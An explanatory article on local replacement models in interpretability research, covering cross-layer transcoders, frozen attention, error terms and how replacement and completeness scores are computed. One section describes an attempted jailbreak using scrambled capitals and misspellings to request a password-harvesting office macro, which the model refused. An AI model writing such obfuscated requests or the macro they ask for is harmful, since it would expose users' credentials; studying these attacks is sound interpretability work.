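# Local replacement models: how a language model is rewritten for one prompt with transcoder features, frozen attention and error terms

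## Why a model is rewritten for a single prompt

A local replacement model is a version of a language model rewritten for a single prompt so that researchers can trace how the model arrived at a particular output. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can understand. On that prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model but computes it with different parts, chosen because it is more often clear what they respond to. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how to build the model and uses it to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how much each part of the computation fed into each later part.

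### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It first turns each input token into a vector, the token's embedding. From there on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds something to it. A layer has an attention part and an MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron. After L layers the vector at a position is therefore a sum:

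```
embedding + attention outputs of layers 1..L + MLP outputs of layers 1..L
```

A final matrix, the unembedding, turns this vector into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own; layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Because the stream is a sum of these additions, one can multiply an early layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix. The product is a "virtual weight" that connects the two layers directly, however many layers lie between them.

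The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a head moves information between positions. Its output at position i is

```
sum over positions j of  A(i,j) · W_O W_V x(j)
```

Here x(j) is the residual stream vector at position j, W_V and W_O are fixed matrices learned in training, and A(i,j) is the attention pattern, a set of weights for how much position i reads from each position up to and including its own. Elhage and colleagues split the head into two circuits. The OV circuit, W_O W_V, is linear and determines what the head moves between positions. The QK circuit determines where the head reads. It uses two more matrices, W_Q and W_K, to compute a score for each pair of positions. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that they add up to one for each position i.

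An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, typically producing four times as many numbers as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number. ReLU, the simplest such function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and a second matrix maps them back to the size of the stream.

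A normalization step also rescales the vector before a layer reads it from the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that most of LayerNorm, the version they studied, is a fixed operation that neighbouring matrices can absorb. The rest divides the vector by a number that depends on the vector itself. RMSNorm, a common simpler variant, also divides by such a number.

### From neurons to features

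Explaining an MLP neuron by neuron mostly fails because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more than thousands of nearly perpendicular directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and the survey cites work in which they arose even though the concepts did not outnumber the neurons.

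The proposed remedy is to train a second network to express a vector inside the model as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to rebuild the vector accurately and penalized for using many units at once. These units are called features, and many are easy to label. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) examines one feature in the small language model GPT-2 Small. The feature's strongest direct connections come from the token fragments "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and it appears to detect Eastern European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

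Features also give shorter explanations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter research model, that make a verb agree with its subject. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison somewhat favors features, because the small circuits also included nodes for whatever the SAEs failed to capture, and one such node can hold a lot of information. But human raters also found features clearly more interpretable than neurons.

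A dictionary of features is only one workable way to divide a model into parts. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A method can therefore describe exactly how features interact without showing whether they were the right features.

### Why nonlinear steps leave attribution undefined

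Given good features, it would be easy to measure how much an early one contributed to a later one if the steps between them were linear. For example, if y = 2a + 3b and a and b both equal 1, removing a lowers y by 2, and it would do so for any value of b. Multiplying the slope of y with respect to a by the value of a also gives 2. The same calculation gives 3 for b, and the two contributions add up to the total, 5.

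For y = ReLU(a + b − 1), with a and b again both 1, y is 1. Removing a reduces y to 0, so a seems to have contributed all of it, and the same test gives the same result for b. But adding a when both inputs start at 0 leaves y at 0, so a has contributed nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a contribution of one half, and multiplying slope by value gives each a contribution of 1. Each of these is a correct answer to a slightly different question, and the function itself gives no reason to prefer one.

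All three nonlinear parts of a transformer cause this problem. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that an SAE feature is usually a dense combination of very many neurons, so a path from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it runs through many units like the one above. In a softmax, raising the score of one position lowers the weight of every other. Normalization makes otherwise unrelated entries of a vector depend on each other. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, changes the first entry to 0.6, but if the 4 is replaced with 0 before normalizing, the first entry becomes 1.

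Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature from slopes, taken either at the model's actual activations or averaged over ten points between those activations and a comparison value. The one-point method needs less compute and was accurate for most of the network, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used the ten-point average. The resulting estimates are usable, but they depend on which approximation is chosen.

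A second drawback is that a connection measured on one input is a poor guide to the same connection on another. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 when a and b are both 1, but 0 when both are 0.4. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example with surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP, but not whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames fail to in other sentences.

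### Substitute, freeze, correct

The local replacement model removes every nonlinear step between features. First, a transcoder replaces the MLPs. A transcoder is a sparse network like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input, so its features span the nonlinear step. Second, researchers run the original model on the prompt, record every attention pattern and normalization denominator, and hold them at those values. Third, at each layer and position they add a constant vector, the error term, equal to the MLP's actual output minus the transcoder's prediction. On that prompt, every residual stream activation and every logit then equals the original model's.

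What is left is a network whose only nonlinear steps are the thresholds at which its features switch on. The input sum of a feature before its threshold, its preactivation, is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms (plus any fixed bias). The contribution of one feature to another is

```
activation of the source × weight from source to target
```

and the weight adds up all the direct routes, through the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads, from the vectors the source writes with to the vector the target reads with. The competing methods of the previous section all agree on this number. Ameisen and colleagues give that as the reason for the whole design: linearity makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation". It covers direct effects only. An effect that passes through a third feature on the way has to get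 past that feature's threshold, and there the old ambiguity returns.

A transcoder is a matrix, a ReLU-like function and another matrix, the same shape as the MLP it replaces. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that its nonlinearity is acceptable because sparsity makes its units interpretable. Each unit can then be treated as a node of the graph, so the nonlinearity sits inside the nodes and never on a connection. Most MLP neurons are too hard to interpret to make good nodes, so paths have to continue through them and their nonlinearity. The transcoder is used to make the nodes interpretable, but the arithmetic would also work with neurons as nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues say that raw MLP neurons can stand in for the transcoder and still give useful results.

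### Where the pieces came from

Much of this was in place by 2021. Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which one runs a model once to collect its attention patterns, then again with those patterns fixed. In a model with attention layers and no MLPs, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. They also sketched how to extend this to MLPs by splitting each neuron's input into contributions from tokens and heads. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own approach as essentially this extension. It made little progress in 2021 because researchers lacked neurons they could interpret, which was a significant limitation because MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

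Transcoders filled the gap. Dunefsky and colleagues, who credit the basic idea to two earlier groups, trained them on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They showed that one transcoder feature's contribution to another at the same position is the source feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, multiplied by the dot product of two trained vectors, which is the same for every prompt. In a blind test on 50 random features of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, which is best read as a tie. Transcoders therefore seemed to make features easier to trace without making them harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues, working on GPT-2 Small in the same year, combined transcoders with fixed attention scores to get a graph in which every connection is linear.

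The practice of keeping the errors comes from Marks and colleagues. Their SAEs left 1–15% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained, and they added the unexplained part to their circuits as separate nodes. Ge and colleagues also had error nodes, which they called "uninterpretable leaf nodes", but removed them before isolating a circuit.

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues combined frozen attention, frozen denominators and error nodes with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They say their graphs follow the same core logic as those of Dunefsky and colleagues, adapted to the CLT.

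### Replacement model and local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with only its MLPs replaced, by the transcoder. It runs on any text and computes its own attention patterns and normalization denominators, without error corrections, so small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow. With their largest CLT for an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's top choice for the next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy tokens on which agreement would mean little. Even so, a model that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's prediction.

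The local replacement model is specific to one prompt because it adds frozen values and error terms recorded from that prompt. Changing one word of the text changes the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the errors, so researchers have to record them again. The transcoder stays the same because it is trained once, on a large body of text. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret the transcoder's prompt-independent connections directly. They succeeded for the addition of small numbers, but found that these connections were often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt.

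The local replacement model has been compared to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. On the chosen prompt, the local replacement model's output matches the original model's exactly, but the two models may compute it differently. Testing whether they do requires perturbing both models and comparing how they respond.

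## The cross-layer transcoder that stands in for the MLPs

Frozen attention and error terms would work with many kinds of replacement for the MLPs, but the choice of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) matters because its features become the nodes of the attribution graph.

### Predicting an output instead of copying it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the vector it receives, so an SAE for an MLP's output needs the MLP to run first. It can describe that output, but unlike a transcoder, it cannot replace the MLP.

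With SAEs, the MLP's neurons also stay in the path of every attribution. Suppose an SAE feature before the MLP has activation z, one after it has activation z', and y is the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues write the slope-times-value attribution from the first to the second as

```
z · (∂z'/∂y) · (∂y/∂z)
```

The last factor involves all of the MLP's neurons and changes with the input. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder removes this factor, so the weight between two transcoder features at the same position is the same for every prompt.

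A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE, since an SAE is given the vector it has to produce. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared the two on Pythia-160M, a small research model, with 32 active features per token. Swapping the SAE's reconstruction into the model raised the next-token prediction loss by 1.10%, and the transcoder's raised it by 1.23%. But the transcoder features were easier to explain. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second run of the same model used the description to pick out the passages that activate the feature. Transcoder features scored 78.7% and SAE features 70.2%. That is a clearer advantage than Dunefsky and colleagues found in their blind test, although their SAEs worked on MLP inputs and these worked on MLP outputs.

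### Encoder, threshold and decoders

A CLT has one layer of features for each MLP of the original model. At a single token position, let x(l) be the residual stream vector that the MLP of layer l reads, and y(l) the vector that this MLP outputs. The CLT computes

```
a(l) = JumpReLU( W_enc(l) · x(l) )

ŷ(l) = sum over k = 1..l of  W_dec(k→l) · a(k)
```

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc(l) is the encoder vector of one feature, and its dot product with x(l) is that feature's preactivation. JumpReLU turns the preactivations into the activations a(l), nearly all of which are zero. It compares each preactivation with a threshold learned separately for each feature. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and all others become zero, so JumpReLU can filter out weak inputs without shrinking strong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, preactivations of 0.4 and 0.8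 become 0 and 0.8. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would turn them into 0 and 0.3.

The second line is the decoder. The matrix W_dec(k→l) contains one vector for each feature of layer k, and this vector is what the feature writes to the MLP output of layer l. For the third MLP the sum has three terms:

```
ŷ(3) = W_dec(1→3) · a(1) + W_dec(2→3) · a(2) + W_dec(3→3) · a(3)
```

A feature thus reads at one layer but can write to several. If a feature in layer 2 has an activation of 1.5, the CLT adds 1.5 times one vector to ŷ(2), 1.5 times another to ŷ(3), and so on up to the last layer. These vectors can point in different directions, and some can be close to zero. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly through the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between. No feature writes to a layer before its own, so information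 still moves through the layers in the original order.

### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts the encoders, thresholds and decoders of all layers together to minimize the sum of two terms. The first is the reconstruction loss:

```
sum over layers l of  ||ŷ(l) − y(l)||²
```

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true MLP outputs. It penalizes mismatches at every layer, whereas a loss on the final logits alone would allow the MLP outputs to differ from the originals as long as the logits were right.

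With only this term, training would have no reason to keep most features at zero. The second term is the sparsity penalty:

```
λ · sum over layers l and features i of  tanh( c · ||W_dec,i(l)|| · a_i(l) )
```

Here a_i(l) is the activation of feature i in layer l, W_dec,i(l) is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end into one long vector, and the bars denote that vector's length. Length times activation is the size of what the feature writes across all layers. If the penalty counted only the activation, training could lower the penalty without changing any output by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

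The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1, and the constant c sets how quickly. *Circuits Updates* (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a set of informal notes on how Anthropic trains SAEs and related networks, uses c = 4. At that setting, a feature that writes a vector of total length 0.1 has a tanh value of 0.38, one of length 0.5 has a value of 0.96, and anything longer than 1 has a value of practically 1. The sum of these values is therefore close to a count of the active features, and λ sets how much each one adds to the penalty.

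Many earlier SAEs, and the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, used an L1 penalty instead, which grows in proportion to the activation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of penalty shrinks the activations of the features it selects. With tanh, shrinking a strong activation barely reduces the penalty, so the activation can stay as large as the reconstruction requires.

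JumpReLU makes this training harder in two ways. First, a tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move it. Conerly and colleagues use a substitute gradient, which treats the threshold as if it had a gradual effect on any preactivation close to it. Second, some features are dead, meaning their preactivations never exceed their thresholds. To counter this, they add a very small penalty on features that fail to activate and raise λ slowly from zero over the whole training run.

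The small penalty can make the result look better than it is. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that the penalty may keep alive features that contribute nothing meaningful to the computation, in a 2025 report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations.

### Training on recordings of the original model

To collect training data for the CLT, researchers run the original model on a large body of text and record the input and output of every MLP at every token. The CLT then learns to predict the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs. Ameisen and colleagues shuffled the recordings token by token, and found that leaving them in order gave significantly worse results. Their largest training run used about 3 billion tokens for the 18-layer test model and about 16 billion for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial Anthropic model they also studied.

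During training, the CLT reads the original model's residual stream, unaltered by its own predictions. A replacement model without error terms reads altered streams at every layer after the first MLP, which helps explain why its top next token matches the original's only half the time. In the local replacement model, the error terms correct the stream on the chosen prompt, so every encoder reads the original model's stream, as in training.

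Lindsey and colleagues tried training GPT-2's transcoders on the model's final behavior as well as on the MLP outputs, by fine-tuning them end to end. The replacement model's predictions moved closer to the original's, but its replacement score did not improve. This score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features rather than ending at error nodes. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried to optimize the replacement score directly in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs, but the results were unstable and noisy. Matching the MLP outputs layer by layer remains the usual objective, although both groups treat it as a proxy for what they want.

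### How close the match is

Two measures of a CLT's quality are its reconstruction error, averaged over layers, and the average number of features active per token, often written L0. The first two rows below show the largest CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, and the third shows the main CLT of Zhuo and colleagues.

| Original model | Features in the CLT | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
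| 18-layer test model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

In the first row, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token, or about five per layer, and these account for most of the MLPs' output. For Haiku, a larger and more capable model, more than a fifth of the output remains unexplained even with three times as many features. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and training data differ and the two groups may normalize the error slightly differently.

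Choosing a lower λ leaves more features active, which reduces the error but makes the graph more crowded. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for active-feature counts in the low hundreds because those gave graphs they could interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found it better to allow more active features in training and prune the graph afterwards. They suggest training with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should contain.

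The share of variance a CLT leaves unexplained also differs widely between layers, which an average hides. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of active features, the unexplained share was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models that process images. Its best CLT explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last of twelve layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. An attribution graph is therefore likely to be least complete in the middle of the model, where Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features.

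A CLT's error falls slowly as the CLT gets larger. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features per layer lowers the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. If the first trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the error would take roughly 76 times as many features.

### Cross-layer against per-layer

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) keeps only the last term of the decoder sum, W_dec(l→l) · a(l), so each MLP gets a separate stand-in of its own. For the 17 MLPs of the 18-layer test model (its first layer has none), PLTs need 17 decoder matrices. In a CLT the first layer's features need 17, the second layer's need 16, and so on down to 1:

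```
17 + 16 + ... + 1  =  17 · 18 / 2  =  153
```

For a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has L(L+1)/2 decoder matrices, while a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) has L. Both have L encoders. Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers, so its CLT has 666 decoder matrices and its PLTs have 36.

Graphs built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) have shorter paths than graphs built with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). A model often strengthens the same piece of information over many layers, and a PLT needs a new feature for it each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 in the PLT graph that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaced them all with features in layer 1. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read and less fragile, because missing one feature in a PLT chain breaks the connection to everything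 before it.

The sparsity penalty explains much of this merging. Suppose a concept must add a vector of length 1 to the output of each of four successive MLPs. With c = 4, four separate features would incur a total penalty of about 4. One feature with four decoder vectors of length 1 has a combined decoder length of 2, the square root of 4, and incurs a penalty of about 1. This reduction is the same whether or not the original model computes the concept in a single step.

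For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, each with 10 million features. Figures from a single prompt may not be typical of the two methods, but a separate comparison over a set of ordinary text prompts also favored the CLT, and they count shorter paths among its most important advantages. CLT graphs also cover more of the computation. On another single prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs, and in averages over many prompts, switching from PLTs to a CLT brought a larger gain than any other change of method they tried.

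Comparing CLTs and PLTs at equal numbers of features favors the CLT, because each of its features has many more parameters. In a model with L layers, the CLT's decoders are about L/2 times as large in total as those of the PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute the CLT still does better on some measures and about as well on others, since it needs fewer features to reach the same quality. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 with roughly equal parameter counts, which allowed the PLTs four times as many features per layer. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores for the same number of active features, but the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". PLTs are therefore a reasonable choice for a group with less computing power, though they produce longer chains to interpret.

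Training a CLT takes a moderate amount of computation for small models, but the amount rises quickly with scale. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-center graphics chip. They estimate about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version, with three times as much training text. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computation. The recorded activations for that run took up about 20 terabytes before compression, though they covered only 300 million tokens.

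### Skip connections and shared budgets

Several groups have changed the stand-in to reduce the error or the cost. Paulo and colleagues proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a plain linear map from the MLP's input to its output:

```
f(x) = W_2 · TopK( W_1 · x + b_1 ) + W_skip · x + b_2
```

TopK is an alternative to JumpReLU that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The extra linear map, or skip connection, is there because a transcoder with 32 active features can vary its output in at most 32 directions while the same features stay active, many fewer than an MLP can. The skip connection supplies a broad linear part of the output, so the features only have to account for the rest. On Pythia-160M, the skip connection reduced the loss increase from 1.23% for the plain transcoder to 0.73%, with no decline in the interpretability scores. On Gemma 2 2B, the loss increase was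 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE.

A skip connection would not interfere with a local replacement model's arithmetic, because attribution can pass through a linear map, as it does through the OV circuit of an attention head. A skip PLT feature also affects the MLP outputs of later layers, much as a CLT feature does, because its output passes through those layers' skip connections. Skip PLTs might therefore have made CLTs unnecessary. When Lindsey and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, however, the reconstruction error fell but the replacement scores did not improve. They suspect that the skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, skip PLTs did show some advantage, though a smaller one than CLTs. CLTs with shared decoder weights, which also save parameters, did not outperform ordinary CLTs.

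Zhuo and colleagues changed how the CLT chooses its active features and left the decoders as they were. The usual extension of TopK to a CLT keeps a fixed number of features in each layer, even though some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. For each token, their Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base together by preactivation times decoder length and keeps the top 360. After training, most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active features each, and the last layer had fewer than one on average. Layer 3 is easy to reconstruct but also had nearly 14, probably because features in early layers can write to every later layer.

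Sharing the budget lowered the overall error only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%. Error fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in the hardest layers but rose in the last nine. Attribution graphs improved somewhat more, with the average replacement score over 100 prompts rising from 0.577 to 0.617. A fixed total also lets the software skip inactive features efficiently, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast in that setup.

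JumpReLU did much worse in the same experiments, with an error of 32.17% at 452 active features and 41.2% of its features dead. This is weak evidence against Ameisen and colleagues' recipe, because Zhuo and colleagues replaced its tanh sparsity penalty with a different one. Lindsey and colleagues, who used the tanh penalty on GPT-2, found that JumpReLU gave the best CLTs but needed more tuning than TopK.

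A shared budget also makes a feature's activation depend on other layers. With Cross-Layer TopK, a feature in layer 3 may switch off because features in layer 30 have higher scores, whereas with JumpReLU its activation depends only on its own preactivation. This causes no difficulty on a fixed prompt, because the original model's run supplies the preactivations of every layer before features are selected. A replacement model running without the original would have to select layer 3's features before computing layer 30, so it would need a different selection rule.

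## Error terms: why they are needed and what they conceal

A transcoder can replace the MLPs on its own, but the resulting replacement model does not reliably match the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for their 18-layer model, the two models agreed on the next token in only 50% of the passages tested.

The agreement rate may make the replacement model look worse than it is. Ameisen and colleagues kept only passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, and these can include many where the top two tokens have similar probabilities. If the original gives its top token a probability of 40% and the next one 35%, a small shift in the logits is enough to swap them. Agreement also rose with the size of the CLT.

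### How small misses grow

In the first layer with an MLP, the CLT reads the same vector that the original MLP would, so its output is wrong only by its own reconstruction error. The residual stream carries this error to every later layer, where the encoders read a slightly wrong vector and compute slightly wrong feature activations. Each of these layers also adds its own reconstruction error.

Thresholds can turn a small error into a large one. A feature might have a threshold of 0.5 and a preactivation of 0.55 given the original model's residual stream. If earlier errors lower the preactivation by 0.1, to 0.45, the activation drops from 0.55 to 0, and the feature writes nothing to this layer or any later one. For a feature with a preactivation of 2, the same error would reduce the activation by only 5%. Errors can also push an inactive feature over its threshold. Because the replacement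 model computes its own attention patterns, errors in the residual stream can make an attention head attend to the wrong position.

Training does not counteract this, because the CLT is trained only on unaltered streams. Image generators can have the same problem. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes transcoders for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and warns that a small error in each block can build up over 16 layers and four denoising steps into a substantially different picture. The paper therefore also compares images for 512 prompts, generated with all 32 MLPs replaced and no corrections.

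### One recorded vector per layer and position

The remedy is to add back what the CLT missed in each layer before the next layer reads the stream. The error term for layer l and token position c is

```
e(l, c)  =  y(l, c) − ŷ(l, c)
```

Here y(l, c) is the output of the original MLP, and ŷ(l, c) is what the CLT predicts when its encoders take the original model's residual stream as input. The error term is a vector of the same size as the residual stream. There is one for each MLP at each token, so a model with 17 MLPs has 204 on a 12-token prompt. Researchers compute them once for the prompt and then hold them constant.

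Adding e(l, c) to the prediction gives the true MLP output, so the next layer receives the original residual stream. If the only correction were made at the final logits, the model's answer would be reproduced, but the features in between would receive altered streams, and the graph would describe activations that never occurred in the original model.

The error is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. It generally varies with the residual stream, so computing it for new text requires running the original MLP. On a fixed prompt, each MLP receives only one input at each position, so the error there has a single value and can be recorded as a constant vector. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these vectors no longer apply on any other input.

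In the attribution graph, each error vector becomes a node. Its contribution to a feature is

```
e(l, c) · J · (encoder vector of the feature)
```

where J is the linear map from layer l and position c to the place where the feature reads, summed over the same direct routes as the weight between two features. The error vector takes the place of a source feature's activation and decoder vectors. Error nodes thus add to a preactivation just as features and tokens do, and the total stays exact.

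Error nodes have no incoming edges, and Ameisen and colleagues say that they "pop out of nowhere". An edge reflects how its target changes with its source, but an error term is held constant. In the original model, the MLP computed the missed part of its output from the residual stream, and the graph omits those causes. A path traced back from the model's output therefore ends when it reaches an error node.

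The feature circuits of Marks and colleagues include edges into error nodes. Their method keeps the original MLPs and attention heads running, so one can estimate what an error node was computed from. These estimates are approximate because they pass through nonlinear components. In a local replacement model, every edge is exact, but the errors cannot be traced back to what produced them.

With a CLT, the source of an error is also hard to locate. The CLT predicts layer 10's MLP output by summing what features in layers 1 to 10 write there, so an error at layer 10 may come from a feature the CLT is missing in layer 3.

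### What happens without the correction

A graph built on the replacement model without error terms would explain that model rather than the original. Every path from tokens to logits would run through features, with nothing left unexplained, but even where the two models predict the same token, their features may have different activations.

Another option is to take the activations from the original model's run and drop the error nodes, as Ge and colleagues did before isolating a circuit. A feature's visible inputs then no longer sum to its preactivation. Suppose a feature has a preactivation of 1.0, of which 0.7 comes from features and tokens and 0.3 from error nodes. Without the error nodes, the visible inputs sum to 0.7, and anyone who reads them as shares of the total will attribute the whole preactivation to the features and tokens. If the feature's threshold is 0.8, the visible inputs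 alone would not have activated it. Keeping the error nodes shows that part of the input is unexplained and how much it contributed.

Error terms correct a poor transcoder as fully as a good one, so an exact match with the original model's output is not evidence that the transcoder is good. If a transcoder always predicted zero, its error terms would equal the full MLP outputs and the match would still be exact. The quality of the replacement depends on how much of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes.

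### A refusal that the graph cannot explain

In some graphs, error nodes hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an attempted jailbreak, a request written to get around a model's safety training. The request, written with scrambled capitals and misspellings such as "EtEIaFTxLRS", asked for an office macro that would search for passwords and apparently send them out. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, so the last part of the computation was visible. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the refusal features could not be traced back to anything in the request. The graph therefore doesn't show whether the model worked out what the words meant or reacted to the strange spelling.

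Ameisen and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the request is unlike most text and the CLT probably predicts the model's activity poorly on it. It is still an awkward weakness for safety research, since attempts to get around a model's training are often deliberately unusual and are among the prompts researchers most want to explain.

On more ordinary prompts, the researchers identified mechanisms despite the error nodes, though they call the resulting circuits only a partial description. Error nodes also don't account for mistakes in labeling features. If a researcher labels a feature too broadly, the explanation is wrong, but the feature still counts as explained.

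### Measuring the share that errors take

The replacement score counts only the influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output through features alone. Ameisen and colleagues also use a more lenient measure, the completeness score. This is the share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

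To calculate them, one ignores the signs of the edges and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Take a graph in which the output gets 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error node, while the feature gets 0.5 from a token and 0.5 from another error node. The only path from the token to the output has strength 0.5 × 0.8, so the replacement score is 0.40. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8:

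```
(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8)  =  0.67
```

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit. The output gets most of its input from the feature, and completeness counts that input as explained even though half of the feature's own input is not.

The first two rows below come from a single prompt for the 18-layer model, "Examiner interviews are available via". The other three are averages that Zhuo and colleagues computed over 100 prompts with their CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base.

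| Transcoder | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, Ameisen and colleagues | 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs, Ameisen and colleagues | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| CLT, Cross-Layer TopK, Zhuo and colleagues | 100 | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| CLT, JumpReLU, Zhuo and colleagues | 100 | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| CLT, fixed number per layer, Zhuo and colleagues | 100 | 0.894 | 0.577 |

The first two rows have nearly the same completeness scores but very different replacement scores, and path length probably explains most of the difference. If every node got a share f of its input from features and tokens, a chain of k edges would have a replacement score of f to the power k. The average path lengths on the capital-city prompt are 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs, so completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78 would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual values. This rough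 calculation mixes two prompts, but it suggests that a typical PLT feature is about as well explained as a CLT feature, and that PLT graphs lose more to errors because their paths are longer.

The JumpReLU row suggests that the scores don't reliably measure accuracy. This CLT had the worst reconstruction error in the comparison but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes. A CLT can thus score better by having more active features in its graphs, even if its reconstructions are less accurate.

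Scores also depend on the choice of prompts, so a score of 0.6 on one set and 0.8 on another need not mean that one transcoder is better. Zhuo and colleagues left out easy tokens, common tokens and tokens that had already appeared in the prompt. Draye and colleagues report higher scores for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, but these are smaller models. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rose for graphs of SAE features as conversations grew from two turns to six. The paper does not explain the increase, but longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or the token embeddings may account for less of the influence.

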